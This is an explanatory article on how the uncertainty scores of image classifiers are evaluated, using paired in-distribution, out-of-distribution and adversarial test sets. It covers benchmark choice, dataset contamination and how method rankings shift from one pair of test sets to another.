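# Evaluating uncertainty in image classifiers with paired in-distribution, out-of-distribution and adversarial test sets

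## What the paired evaluation is and why it is used

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Many classifiers also output an uncertainty score for each image, which is higher when the classification is less certain. A hospital might use the score to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, and a factory might use it to flag unusual parts for a person to inspect. Paired evaluation is the usual way to test whether the score is suitable for such uses. The evaluator takes the ordinary test images and a second set that should get higher scores, then measures how well the score alone separates the two sets.

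Each pair consists of an in-distribution (ID) set and either an out-of-distribution (OOD) set or an adversarial set. The ID set contains held-out images from the same source and classes as the training data. An OOD set contains images whose true class is not one the model can predict, such as a photograph of a shoe shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. An adversarial set contains images with a small computed change, often too small for a person to notice, meant to alter the model's prediction or its uncertainty.

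Evaluators use paired test sets because nobody can label an image with the uncertainty that a given model ought to have about it. Labels give the correct class, which is enough to measure accuracy, but the right uncertainty would depend on the image, the training data and what the model learned from them. Labels also let evaluators check calibration across many predictions, such as whether those made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But calibration is informative only when the correct answer is one of the model's classes, and a digit classifier has no correct class for a shoe. Evaluators do often know which images a model should be less sure about. A digit classifier, for example, should be less sure about a shoe than about a new image of a digit. The paired test checks this ordering without requiring anyone to specify how large the difference should be.

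### Where an uncertainty score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which people usually read as class probabilities. The largest of them is the softmax confidence, and one minus the confidence is about the simplest uncertainty score there is. Its absolute value deserves little trust. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the average confidence came out at 91%. They put this down to the exponential in the formula: a minor addition to one raw number can shift a great deal of probability.

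Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities and not only the top one:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. The maximum is log K for K classes, or about 2.30 for ten classes with natural logarithms.

Both of these scores mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fair coin, where a perfect model assigns heads a probability of one half and further training would not improve on that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could in principle remove it. A smudged digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9 is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and the shoe is an example of epistemic uncertainty.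 A softmax output split evenly between two classes could result from either kind.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the chosen class of models and features. Still, the distinction explains why researchers looked for scores beyond softmax. To represent uncertainty about its own probabilities, a model needs a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, write that some methods produce that distribution indirectly, by running several predictors, while others have a single network output it directly.

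A deep ensemble belongs to the indirect kind and consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The evaluator averages their predicted class probabilities and can use the entropy of that average as the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average of the members' own entropies leaves the mutual information, which measures how much their predictions differ and is the common choice for the epistemic part. With two members and two classes, for example, both members might assign 50% to each class. The average is then also 50/50, with an entropy of log 2 (about 0.69), and the mutual information is zero because both predictions show the same ambiguity in the image. If one member instead assigns all its probability to the first class and the other assigns all of its probability to the second, the average and its entropy stay the same, but the mutual information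 rises to 0.69 because each member's own entropy is zero.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one trained network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at every training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same image through the network many times, and uses the passes in place of the ensemble's members in the formulas above. This avoids training several networks, but each prediction still needs many passes. Both methods assume that the members, or the passes, will disagree about unfamiliar images. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, as Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, so several networks can be wrong about the shoe in the same way.

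An evidential model is a classifier that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, so a single pass gives both a prediction and an uncertainty score. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced the approach. They replaced the softmax layer with one that cannot produce negative numbers and treated its outputs e_k as amounts of evidence for each class. The quantities that follow are simple:

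- α_k = e_k + 1 is the Dirichlet parameter for class k.
- S = Σ_k α_k is the total, also called the Dirichlet strength.
- α_k / S is the expected probability of class k.
- u = K / S is the uncertainty.

With no evidence, every α_k is 1, S equals K, and u is 1. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, the network assigns 40 units of evidence to the first class and none to the others. This makes α 41 for the first class and 1 for each of the other nine, so S is 50, u is 0.2, and the expected probability of the first class is 0.82.

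If the 40 units instead fall evenly on two classes, S is still 50 and u is still 0.2, but the two leading classes each have an expected probability of 0.42, and the entropy of the expected probabilities rises from about 0.87 to about 1.35. So u depends only on the amount of evidence, while entropy also depends on whether the evidence conflicts. Two people can therefore evaluate the same evidential model on the same images and get different results because one used u and the other used entropy, so a result is hard to interpret unless the paper names the score. Sensoy and colleagues switched to entropy when they compared their model with others, because the other methods had no u.

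This evidential model is trained only on ID images, with a loss function that rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for wrong ones. Training does not guarantee that the model will also produce little evidence for an OOD image, such as a shoe. That depends on how the network generalises, so it has to be tested.

### The evaluation in five steps

The test runs as follows.

1. Train the classifier on the ID training data.
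2. Compute the uncertainty score of every image in the ID test set.
3. Compute the same score, with the same model and the same settings, for every image in the OOD or adversarial set.
4. Compare the two groups of scores.
5. Report the classification accuracy beside the result.

For the fourth step, nearly everyone reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random OOD or adversarial image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID image. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUROC well under 50% means that the OOD or adversarial images tend to get lower uncertainty scores than the ID images.

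A classifier's confidence can help separate ID images from OOD images even when it is far too high on the OOD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, and then showed it pictures of scenes from another collection, SUN. Its average confidence on the scenes was 72%, although they belonged to none of the ten classes. Its confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images was usually higher still, and the AUROC was 95%. With MNIST as the ID set and notMNIST, a set of printed letters, as the OOD set, the average confidence on the letters was 92%, and the AUROC was still 85%.

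The evaluation needs an ID test set because, without one, the easiest way to do well is to be unsure about everything. For example, Sensoy and colleagues plotted the distribution of entropy on the OOD images only, where the ideal curve was maximum entropy throughout. A model that assigned a probability of one tenth to each class for every image would have produced that ideal curve. They guard against this by also reporting accuracy on the ID test sets, where they count a totally uncertain prediction as a failure. Their evidential model scored 99.3% on MNIST, against 99.1% to 99.5% for the models they compared it with, so it was clearly not defaulting to total uncertainty on ordinary digits.

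Another reason to report accuracy in the fifth step is that the separation result evaluates only the uncertainty score, and a method that improves separation may make the classifier less accurate. For an adversarial pair, the report should also include accuracy on the attacked images, because it shows how often the attack succeeded. In the experiments of Sensoy and colleagues with attacked MNIST digits, the dropout model kept the highest accuracy but was highly confident in its wrong answers. The evidential model made more mistakes but assigned high uncertainty to them. A reader would therefore have chosen a different model depending on whether they saw only the accuracies or only the uncertainties.

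### The reasons for the two pairings

OOD images test whether the score rises on unfamiliar content. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who present *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, explain that researchers mostly use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. Images from a distribution absent from the training data are the clearest case of missing knowledge, so epistemic uncertainty should be systematically higher on them. The pairing is also practical, because it takes almost no extra work to establish which images should receive higher uncertainty. If a classifier is trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five, as in the experiment by Sensoy and colleagues, every prediction on those other classes is wrong by construction and no confident answer is justified.

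OOD detection is an imperfect proxy, however. Kotelevskii and colleagues observe that class probabilities have no interpretable meaning for an OOD image. For example, there is no correct way to divide probability among the ten digits for a photograph of an animal. In their view, OOD detection depends more on how likely an image is under the training distribution than on which class it belongs to. That would explain why scores based on distance or density do well at it. A score can therefore do well on an OOD pair by detecting unusual images but still be a poor guide to which ID images the model will get wrong, which needs to be tested separately.

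Uncertainty may not cleanly separate the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets, even when they look nothing alike. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) compares the entropies that a Monte Carlo dropout model produces on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Some of the clothes get very low entropy and some of the digits get high entropy. The AUROC summarises this overlap, which includes the clothes that the model confidently mistakes for digits.

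Adversarial images test whether a model's confidence score remains reliable under a worst-case change to familiar content. The images in an OOD set are not selected to be hard for the particular model being tested, whereas an attacker looks for changes that will make that model fail. In the set-up of Kopetzki and colleagues, the attacker follows the gradient of the model's loss to the most damaging change it can find while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. A picture of a frog still looks like a frog to a human viewer, but the model may misclassify it, and the evaluation measures what happens to the confidence score when it does.

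Their answer was discouraging. They tested four models that output Dirichlet distributions, the evidential model among them, and used attacks whose only aim was to change the predicted class. Accuracy collapsed, and none of the models detected the attacks at anything like a matching rate. In one example from CIFAR-10 a frog became a deer or a bird, with a certainty similar to that of the original, correct prediction or even higher. Nobody had tried to manipulate the uncertainty. It simply failed to move. Two of the models did detect a weaker, one-step attack more often than the stronger iterative one, which suggests that a score can look respectable against a feeble attacker and offer little against a better one. (Whether the ideal model would flag the altered frog or just go on calling it a frog is a matter of dispute, and Kopetzki and colleagues prefer the latter.)

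Both pairs are needed because OOD and adversarial images are abnormal in nearly opposite ways. A typical OOD image differs from the training images in everything a person would notice, and nobody has tuned it against the model. An adversarial image shows the same thing as an ordinary test image, but its pixels have been changed slightly to exploit the model's weaknesses. A score that tracks unfamiliar shapes and textures may therefore not respond to the attacked frog, and one that picks up the faint noise of an attack may not respond to a clean photograph of a shoe.

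Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) note in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* that several refinements of evidential models improve OOD detection, but that gradient-based attacks can still make those models treat inputs as in-distribution. They illustrate the weakness with a standard evidential model trained on MNIST and a single Fashion-MNIST image. As the attack grows stronger, the total evidence rises until it crosses the threshold between OOD and ID, and the model accepts the clothing image as a digit. Testing only on unaltered clothing images would not have revealed this weakness.

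Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured the opposite direction indirectly in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They tuned their detector once on OOD images and once on attacked images only, then tested both versions on OOD images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, the OOD set was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the ID images, the first version detected 91.9% of the house numbers and the second detected 41.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on LSUN, another set of scenes, the difference was less than one percentage point. The features that reveal an attacked image therefore sometimes reveal an OOD image too, but there seems to be no way to know in advance when they will.

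### How the two pairings came together

The OOD pairing in its present form goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead took existing public datasets, treated one as in-distribution and others as out-of-distribution, and named the task "out-of-distribution detection". Their softmax baseline needed no extra training, and five years later the survey still described it as nontrivial to beat. They used AUROC as a main metric, which is a large part of why later papers can be compared. They left adversarial images to a separate paper, and for a while other researchers also studied the two problems separately.

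Two papers from the summer of 2018 combined OOD and adversarial tests. In June, Sensoy and colleagues tested their evidential model on printed letters, held-out CIFAR-10 classes, and images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. They reported entropy and accuracy curves but no AUROC. The evidential model did much better than its rivals on the OOD images, and its wrong answers on attacked images had the highest uncertainty. The evidence for the adversarial result was weaker because the networks were small and the attack took only one step. Kopetzki and colleagues later tested the same type of model and found that it was not robust to iterative attacks.

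Lee and colleagues followed in July and used the same metric, AUROC, for both OOD and adversarial detection. They wrote that most earlier work had evaluated one or the other but not both, and that they knew of no detector that worked well on both. They scored each image by the Mahalanobis distance from its internal features to the nearest class average. This distance takes the spread of the data into account. They tested several OOD sets and four attacks, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID sets. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 99.1% with SVHN as the OOD set. It was 95.8% for the attack of Carlini and Wagner, a slower and more careful method than FGSM, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector.

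These numbers are strong, but the word "unified" in the title needs some care. The detector combines distances from many layers of the network, and in the main experiments Lee and colleagues fitted the weights of that combination separately for each pair, using examples of the kind of image it would then have to detect. Those experiments therefore used the same method for both tasks, but no single fitted detector was tested on both. The attacks targeted the classifier and did not take the distance score into account.

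Recent work keeps the scheme and mostly varies the datasets. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), pairs MNIST with Fashion-MNIST and with Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. It pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN and with Intel Image, a set of landscapes and buildings, and it adds FGSM attacks of several strengths on MNIST. Barker and colleagues also test both kinds of pair, using gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, and report how many images of each set the model accepts. Their own method checks whether the evidence stays consistent under harmless transformations of the image. They report that it reduces accepted OOD images by up to about 55% and accepted adversarial images by up to about 90%. A version of that work appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*.

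Hofman and colleagues work at a larger scale, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as their ID set. Their near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the ID set, are SSB-hard and NINCO. Their far-OOD sets, which resemble it only loosely, are photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist and close-ups of surfaces from Textures. They test three standard tasks: OOD detection, active learning (using uncertainty to choose which images to label next) and selective prediction (withholding the least certain answers). They do not test attacked images, so the habit Lee and colleagues criticized in 2018 has not entirely disappeared. On the far-OOD pairs, a deep ensemble clearly beat the single softmax network. The evidential model of Sensoy and colleagues, which had performed best on printed letters eight years earlier, was among the worst.

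## Choosing the out-of-distribution sets

Changing the OOD set alone can reverse a comparison between two scores. Choosing the sets therefore needs as much care as the later calculations, and it starts with deciding what counts as OOD.

### New classes and familiar classes in a new style

A test image can differ from the training images in two ways. In semantic shift, its class is new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a photograph of a horse. In covariate shift, the class is familiar but the image looks different, as with a blurred photograph or a painting of a dog. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines out-of-distribution images by semantic shift alone, as do most benchmarks.

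In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) formally define a distribution as OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of its probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. Taken literally, this definition would include paintings of dogs when the training data contains only photographs. But Zhang and colleagues count such paintings as ID because "dog" is one of the classes, so in practice the list of classes determines what is OOD.

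The distinction matters because high uncertainty is the only good outcome for the horse, while a good classifier may correctly identify the blurred dog, which belongs to one of its classes. If the evaluator puts blurred dogs in the OOD set, a model that recognises them confidently scores worse than one that does not.

Some uses require a warning about covariate shift. A hospital, for example, would want to know if a classifier was less accurate on its images. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained classifiers to recognise four standard views in fetal ultrasound: abdomen, brain, femur and thorax. Accuracy dropped on images of the same views from another site, and further on images from African clinics with less advanced scanners.

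The best detector depended on the kind of shift, though. Wong and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four classification tasks, including identifying the view and identifying the scanner model. With almost every method, the scanner classifier was best at detecting the images from other sites. The view classifier was by far the best at detecting new views from the original source. A single mixed OOD set would have hidden this difference, so an evaluator who cares about both kinds of shift should test each with its own pair of sets.

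### The full-spectrum setting

OpenOOD v1.5 is a public benchmark that runs about 40 detection methods on the same datasets. Its standard setting pairs an ordinary ID test set with OOD sets of new classes. The full-spectrum setting keeps the same OOD sets but adds covariate-shifted images to the ID side, so a method has to accept a blurred photograph of a known class and still reject new classes. For ImageNet, the added images come from ImageNet-C (photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (the same classes in other styles, such as paintings) and ImageNet-V2 (a newer collection of photographs that imitates the original).

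This makes the task much harder. Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs for softmax confidence on a ResNet-50, a standard image network:

| Setting | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Accuracy on the ID side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.02% | 85.23% | 76.18% |
| Full-spectrum | 60.79% | 72.32% | 54.35% |

Most of the other methods also lost more than ten points on the near-OOD sets. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. The best full-spectrum result on these sets was 69.66%. Since the OOD images are the same in both settings, the drop means that existing scores rise for a change of style as well as for a new class.

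Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that a model which abstains on such images wastes its ability to recognise them. But the classifier gets almost half of the enlarged ID set wrong, as the table shows, and full-spectrum AUROC penalises a high score on a corrupted image of a dog even when the classifier labels it a cat. Some of those high scores may be useful to someone who wants to catch mistakes, though they would do better to test directly how well the score detects errors than to rely on either setting.

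### Near and far sets

The next choice is how closely the OOD images should resemble the ID images. Zhang and colleagues give every ID set a near group and a far group. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), and the far group is MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 (scenes). For ImageNet-1K, the usual thousand-class version, the near group is SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O (a broad mixture of photographs).

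The CIFAR out-of-distribution (OOD) sets are divided into near and far by content, since both near sets show objects and the far sets show digits, patterns or scenery. ImageNet's classes are too varied for a clear division by content, so its OOD sets are divided by how hard existing methods found them. The greater difficulty of near-OOD detection on ImageNet therefore follows from how the sets were grouped and is not a separate finding.

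Grouping by content can also fail to predict difficulty. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, softmax confidence reached 80.27% on the near group but only 77.76% on the far group. A report should still give the result for a "far" set separately, because readers cannot assume it was easy.

On ImageNet, near-OOD sets leave more room for improvement than far-OOD sets. The best near-OOD AUROC in the published benchmark was 82.16%, achieved by combining AugMix, which trains the network on randomly distorted images, with ASH, which removes many of a late layer's activations before computing the score. The same combination reached 96.05% on the far-OOD sets. These figures come from a ResNet-50 and date from the benchmark's publication, so they are a reference point for new methods rather than the best results as of 2026. The 2026 benchmark of Hofman and colleagues still uses the two near-OOD sets.

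The weight each group gets should depend on the classifier's intended use. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, suggest that average difficulty may matter most for an entertainment app, while a medical system needs good results on the hardest cases. A skin clinic's classifier may well receive images of a disease that resembles one it was trained on, but it will rarely receive a picture of a house number.

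### Removing images that contain an ID class

Images in an OOD set can still show an ID class. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each OOD set commonly used with ImageNet and counted those that contained an object from any of the thousand ImageNet classes. The share was 59.5% for a version of Places, 57.0% for Species (photographs of living things), 41.6% for SSB-hard and 25.6% for Textures, but only 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist. The researchers did not count unclear images, so borderline cases do not explain the high figures.

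Contamination happens in two ways. Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Comparing the two lists of classes can catch this. In other cases the class is new but a particular image contains something familiar, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky" or a zebra in a picture labelled "striped". Catching these requires looking at the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that an automatic filter for hard cases would need the same detector that the test is supposed to help develop.

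Contaminated sets penalise good models in particular. One picture in their paper shows a flying fox, a bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. The weaker ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as a success.

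To measure the effect of contamination, Bitterwolf and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images and recorded the share of OOD images it also accepted, before and after removing the contaminated ones. For a Vision Transformer on Species, cleaning lowered that share by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance of Lee and colleagues. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had made both methods look worse than they were and understated the difference between them. For one strong detector, over 85% of the Species images counted as errors contained an ID object.

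They then built a clean set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological taxonomies to make sure it lay outside all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan, for example, because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though the scientific name attached to that class refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, using a model's top five predictions as a reminder of which ID classes to look for, and removed any image that contained or might contain an ID object.

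NINCO is difficult even without the contamination. The best detector tested accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals were recognisable, since a classifier trained on a larger set of classes that included "fur seal" identified 92% of them.

The problem has not gone away, because SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD v1.5's near group for ImageNet. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 41.6% of SSB-hard really is ID and that an ideal score treats those images like any other ID images. It would rank the truly new images correctly every time and the others correctly half of the time, for an AUROC of

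0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2%.

Averaging that limit with 100% on NINCO would give a group result of 89.6%. A score could beat that only by assigning high uncertainty to images that contain an ID class. The true limit is uncertain, because some of the ID objects are small or partly hidden and OpenOOD's version of SSB-hard may not have exactly the same share of them. Even so, the near-group average understates how well a good score works, and the NINCO result alone is easier to interpret.

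Pretraining can also expose a network to classes that are absent from its final training set. Many image classifiers are first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes the classes in SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than on the others, and found no substantial difference. That is reassuring, but it is only one experiment, so an evaluation should state the pretraining data.

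### Matching resolution, compression and preprocessing

Images from two sources usually differ in more than content. They may have different resolutions, crops or levels of file compression, and a score that responds to any of these can separate the sets without detecting new classes. MNIST digits, for instance, are grey and 28 pixels wide, so an evaluator has to enlarge them and copy them into three colour channels before a CIFAR-10 classifier can process them. A rule that checked only for the absence of colour would then separate the two sets almost perfectly.

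Unintended differences between test sets have affected published results. Earlier papers often used resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet as OOD sets for CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues excluded both because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. In the ultrasound study, Wong and colleagues included new views from a second site to test for unfamiliar anatomy, but the scanner classifier did slightly better on them than the view classifier. They think this is because some of these images came from different probes or settings, so the test partly measured a change of equipment.

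The safest remedy is to take both sets from one source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection, which is one reason they make a good near pair. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, took both sets from ImageNet. They used a trained network to compute average features for each class, arranged the classes in a tree by similarity, and took 266 classes from one side as ID and 266 from the other as OOD. They argue that pairs from separate collections, such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reveal little about uncertainty in realistic conditions.

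However, their approach rules out existing ImageNet classifiers, which have already learned the OOD classes. The two groups match in file properties, but they probably differ in appearance because they come from opposite sides of the tree. The pair may therefore be easier to tell apart than one made from neighbouring classes.

When the images must come from different sources, the evaluator should put both sets through the same resizing, cropping, file format and normalisation. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this even for artificial test images such as plain black squares, which they saved with the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet photographs. The evaluator can also process ordinary ID images in the same way as the OOD set, for example by shrinking, enlarging and recompressing them. If the classifier's uncertainty rises about as much on these images as on the OOD images, the pair mostly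 measures the effect of file processing.

### What the common pairs test

The pairs most common in papers test quite different abilities. For the ImageNet sets, the last column of the table includes the share of contaminated images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

| ID set | OOD set | What the pair tests | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Detecting images that are not writing at all | Very different content, so a good result proves little |
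| MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST (KMNIST) | Detecting unfamiliar handwritten symbols | Still small, simple grey images |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | Detecting letters in similar handwriting | O and I can look exactly like 0 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Detecting digits with a classifier of animals and vehicles | The sets differ in style as well as in class |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Detecting new objects in photographs from the same source | Some classes are close relatives, such as trucks and pickup trucks |
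| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | Detecting classes closely related to the ID classes | 41.6% contaminated |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | Detecting 64 difficult classes in checked images | Small, and its classes are not a random sample |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist | Detecting 110 species of plant | Narrow range of content; 2.5% contaminated |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | Detecting surfaces and patterns | 25.6% contaminated |
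| ImageNet-1K | OpenImage-O | Detecting a broad mixture of new content | 4.9% contaminated |

The MNIST pairs are useful for finding mistakes in code, because they run in minutes and a sensible method should do well on them, but they are weak evidence of how a method will perform on larger problems. For ImageNet, the best starting points are NINCO, which is hard, and OpenImage-O, which is broad. Both contain almost no images of ImageNet classes.

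### Grading OOD classes by difficulty

A fixed OOD set can also be unfair to particular models. ImageNet-O contains images that its makers picked because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on it, and ResNet-50 did worst. That ranking reflects how the images were chosen more than the quality of ResNet-50.

Galil and colleagues instead build a separate test for each model. The procedure has five steps.

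1. Start from ImageNet-21K and remove the ID classes, their broader and narrower categories (such as "bear" when "brown bear" is an ID class), and objects that usually appear together with an ID class.
2. Take 200 images of each remaining class, and set 50 of them aside for the final test.
3. Run the model on the other 150 and compute its average confidence for each class. Higher confidence means a harder class.
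4. Sort the classes from easiest to hardest, and form every possible group of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
5. Choose eleven groups at equal steps along this order, from level 0 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest), and compute the AUROC for each with the images set aside in step 2.

In an earlier version of the work, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022), 12,563 classes remained after the filtering, which makes 11,564 overlapping groups.

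AUROC fell for every model as the level rose, and at level 10 it was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Most classes appeared at every level for at least one model, so difficulty depends heavily on the model. A few classes were hard for nearly all the models. The viceroy butterfly looks almost the same as the monarch, which is an ID class, and every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

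Models are harder to compare when each is tested on different classes, but Galil and colleagues show that they can still be compared at the hardest level. Suppose model A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest classes than model B has on B's hardest classes. Model A must do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so it also beats B there. The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence have the lowest AUROC, which is likely but not guaranteed. A mirror-image argument works at level 0, but neither argument works for the levels in between.

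The near-chance result at level 10 should also be interpreted with some caution. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 38.2% of the images they sampled from this benchmark, and some whole classes that overlapped with ID classes, such as "orange tree" with "orange". A model will tend to be confident about those images, so sorting classes by confidence probably puts contaminated classes at the hard end, where some apparent failures would be correct recognitions.

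### How rankings change from pair to pair

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the pair of test sets. The table gives AUROCs for five scores that anyone can add to a trained classifier. KNN measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the most similar training images. ViM combines the classifier's raw outputs with a measure of how unusual the features are.

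| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20% | 89.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |

ASH is the worst of the five on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results come from a smaller model, so that comparison changes the network as well as the data. The two ImageNet columns are a cleaner test because they share the same classifier and ID images. ViM beats softmax confidence by more than seven points on the far group but loses to it by about four on the near group. A paper that reported only one group could therefore favor either method, depending on which group it chose.

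Swapping the ID and OOD sets can also change how methods rank. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set and the near-OOD group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, ViM scores slightly higher than softmax confidence (88.68% against 88.03%). When CIFAR-100 is the ID set and the near-OOD group is CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, ViM scores well below it (74.98% against 80.27%). Each figure is an average over two OOD sets, and only one of the two is part of the swap. Still, a difference is to be expected, because the CIFAR-100 classifier is 77% accurate, against 95% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, so it is less confident on its own ID images and has learned different features.

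Some recent studies deliberately swap the ID and OOD sets. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA (photographs of faces) in turn as the ID set. It tests each against four OOD sets: the other two, CIFAR-100 and a set of textures, for a total of twelve pairs.

A detector's performance depends on the classifier as well as the pair of test sets. The Mahalanobis distance does badly in the table, but the best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues found for NINCO used it with a pretrained Vision Transformer. They also tried very easy images, such as plain black, white or grey squares. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the transformer rejected all of these images, while a ConvNeXt without the extra pretraining accepted them all. A broken or covered camera could send such images to a real system, and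 they take almost no effort to include in a test.

Some changes of OOD set leave the ranking of models largely the same. Galil and colleagues compared models at several levels of OOD difficulty, with softmax confidence as the score throughout. The ranking at the easiest level had a correlation of 0.846 with the ranking at the middle level, where 1 would mean an identical order. Its correlation with the ranking at the hardest level was only 0.376, so easy sets are a poor guide to the hardest cases. They conclude that a few levels are usually enough to choose a model, but only if the score stays the same.

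### How many pairs a claim needs

No fixed number of pairs is enough for every claim. A paper that says only that its model can tell digits from clothes needs one pair. The results above suggest these minimums for broader claims:

- **One classifier on one ID set:** two near-OOD sets and two far-OOD sets. One of each would show whether the result depends on similarity, but a second is necessary to tell a general pattern from a peculiarity of one dataset.
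- **One scoring method against another:** the same four sets for at least two ID sets of different sizes, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and more than one type of network. If two of the datasets can exchange roles, the evaluator should test both directions.
- **Robustness to covariate shift:** separate sets for that purpose, with a clear statement of whether the score is supposed to accept or reject them.

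The four standard benchmarks in OpenOOD v1.5 contain 22 pairs of in-distribution and OOD sets, across which Zhang and colleagues found no method that was consistently best. Researchers who tune a method on OOD images need additional OOD sets for tuning, with classes that do not appear in the test sets.

The results for each pair should appear separately, since an average can hide a failure. Four pairs at 95% and one at 55% average 87%, which looks respectable although the score is nearly useless on the fifth pair. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend also reporting results for individual OOD classes where the data allow it. Readers who plan to use the classifier can then look up the classes that resemble what it will encounter.

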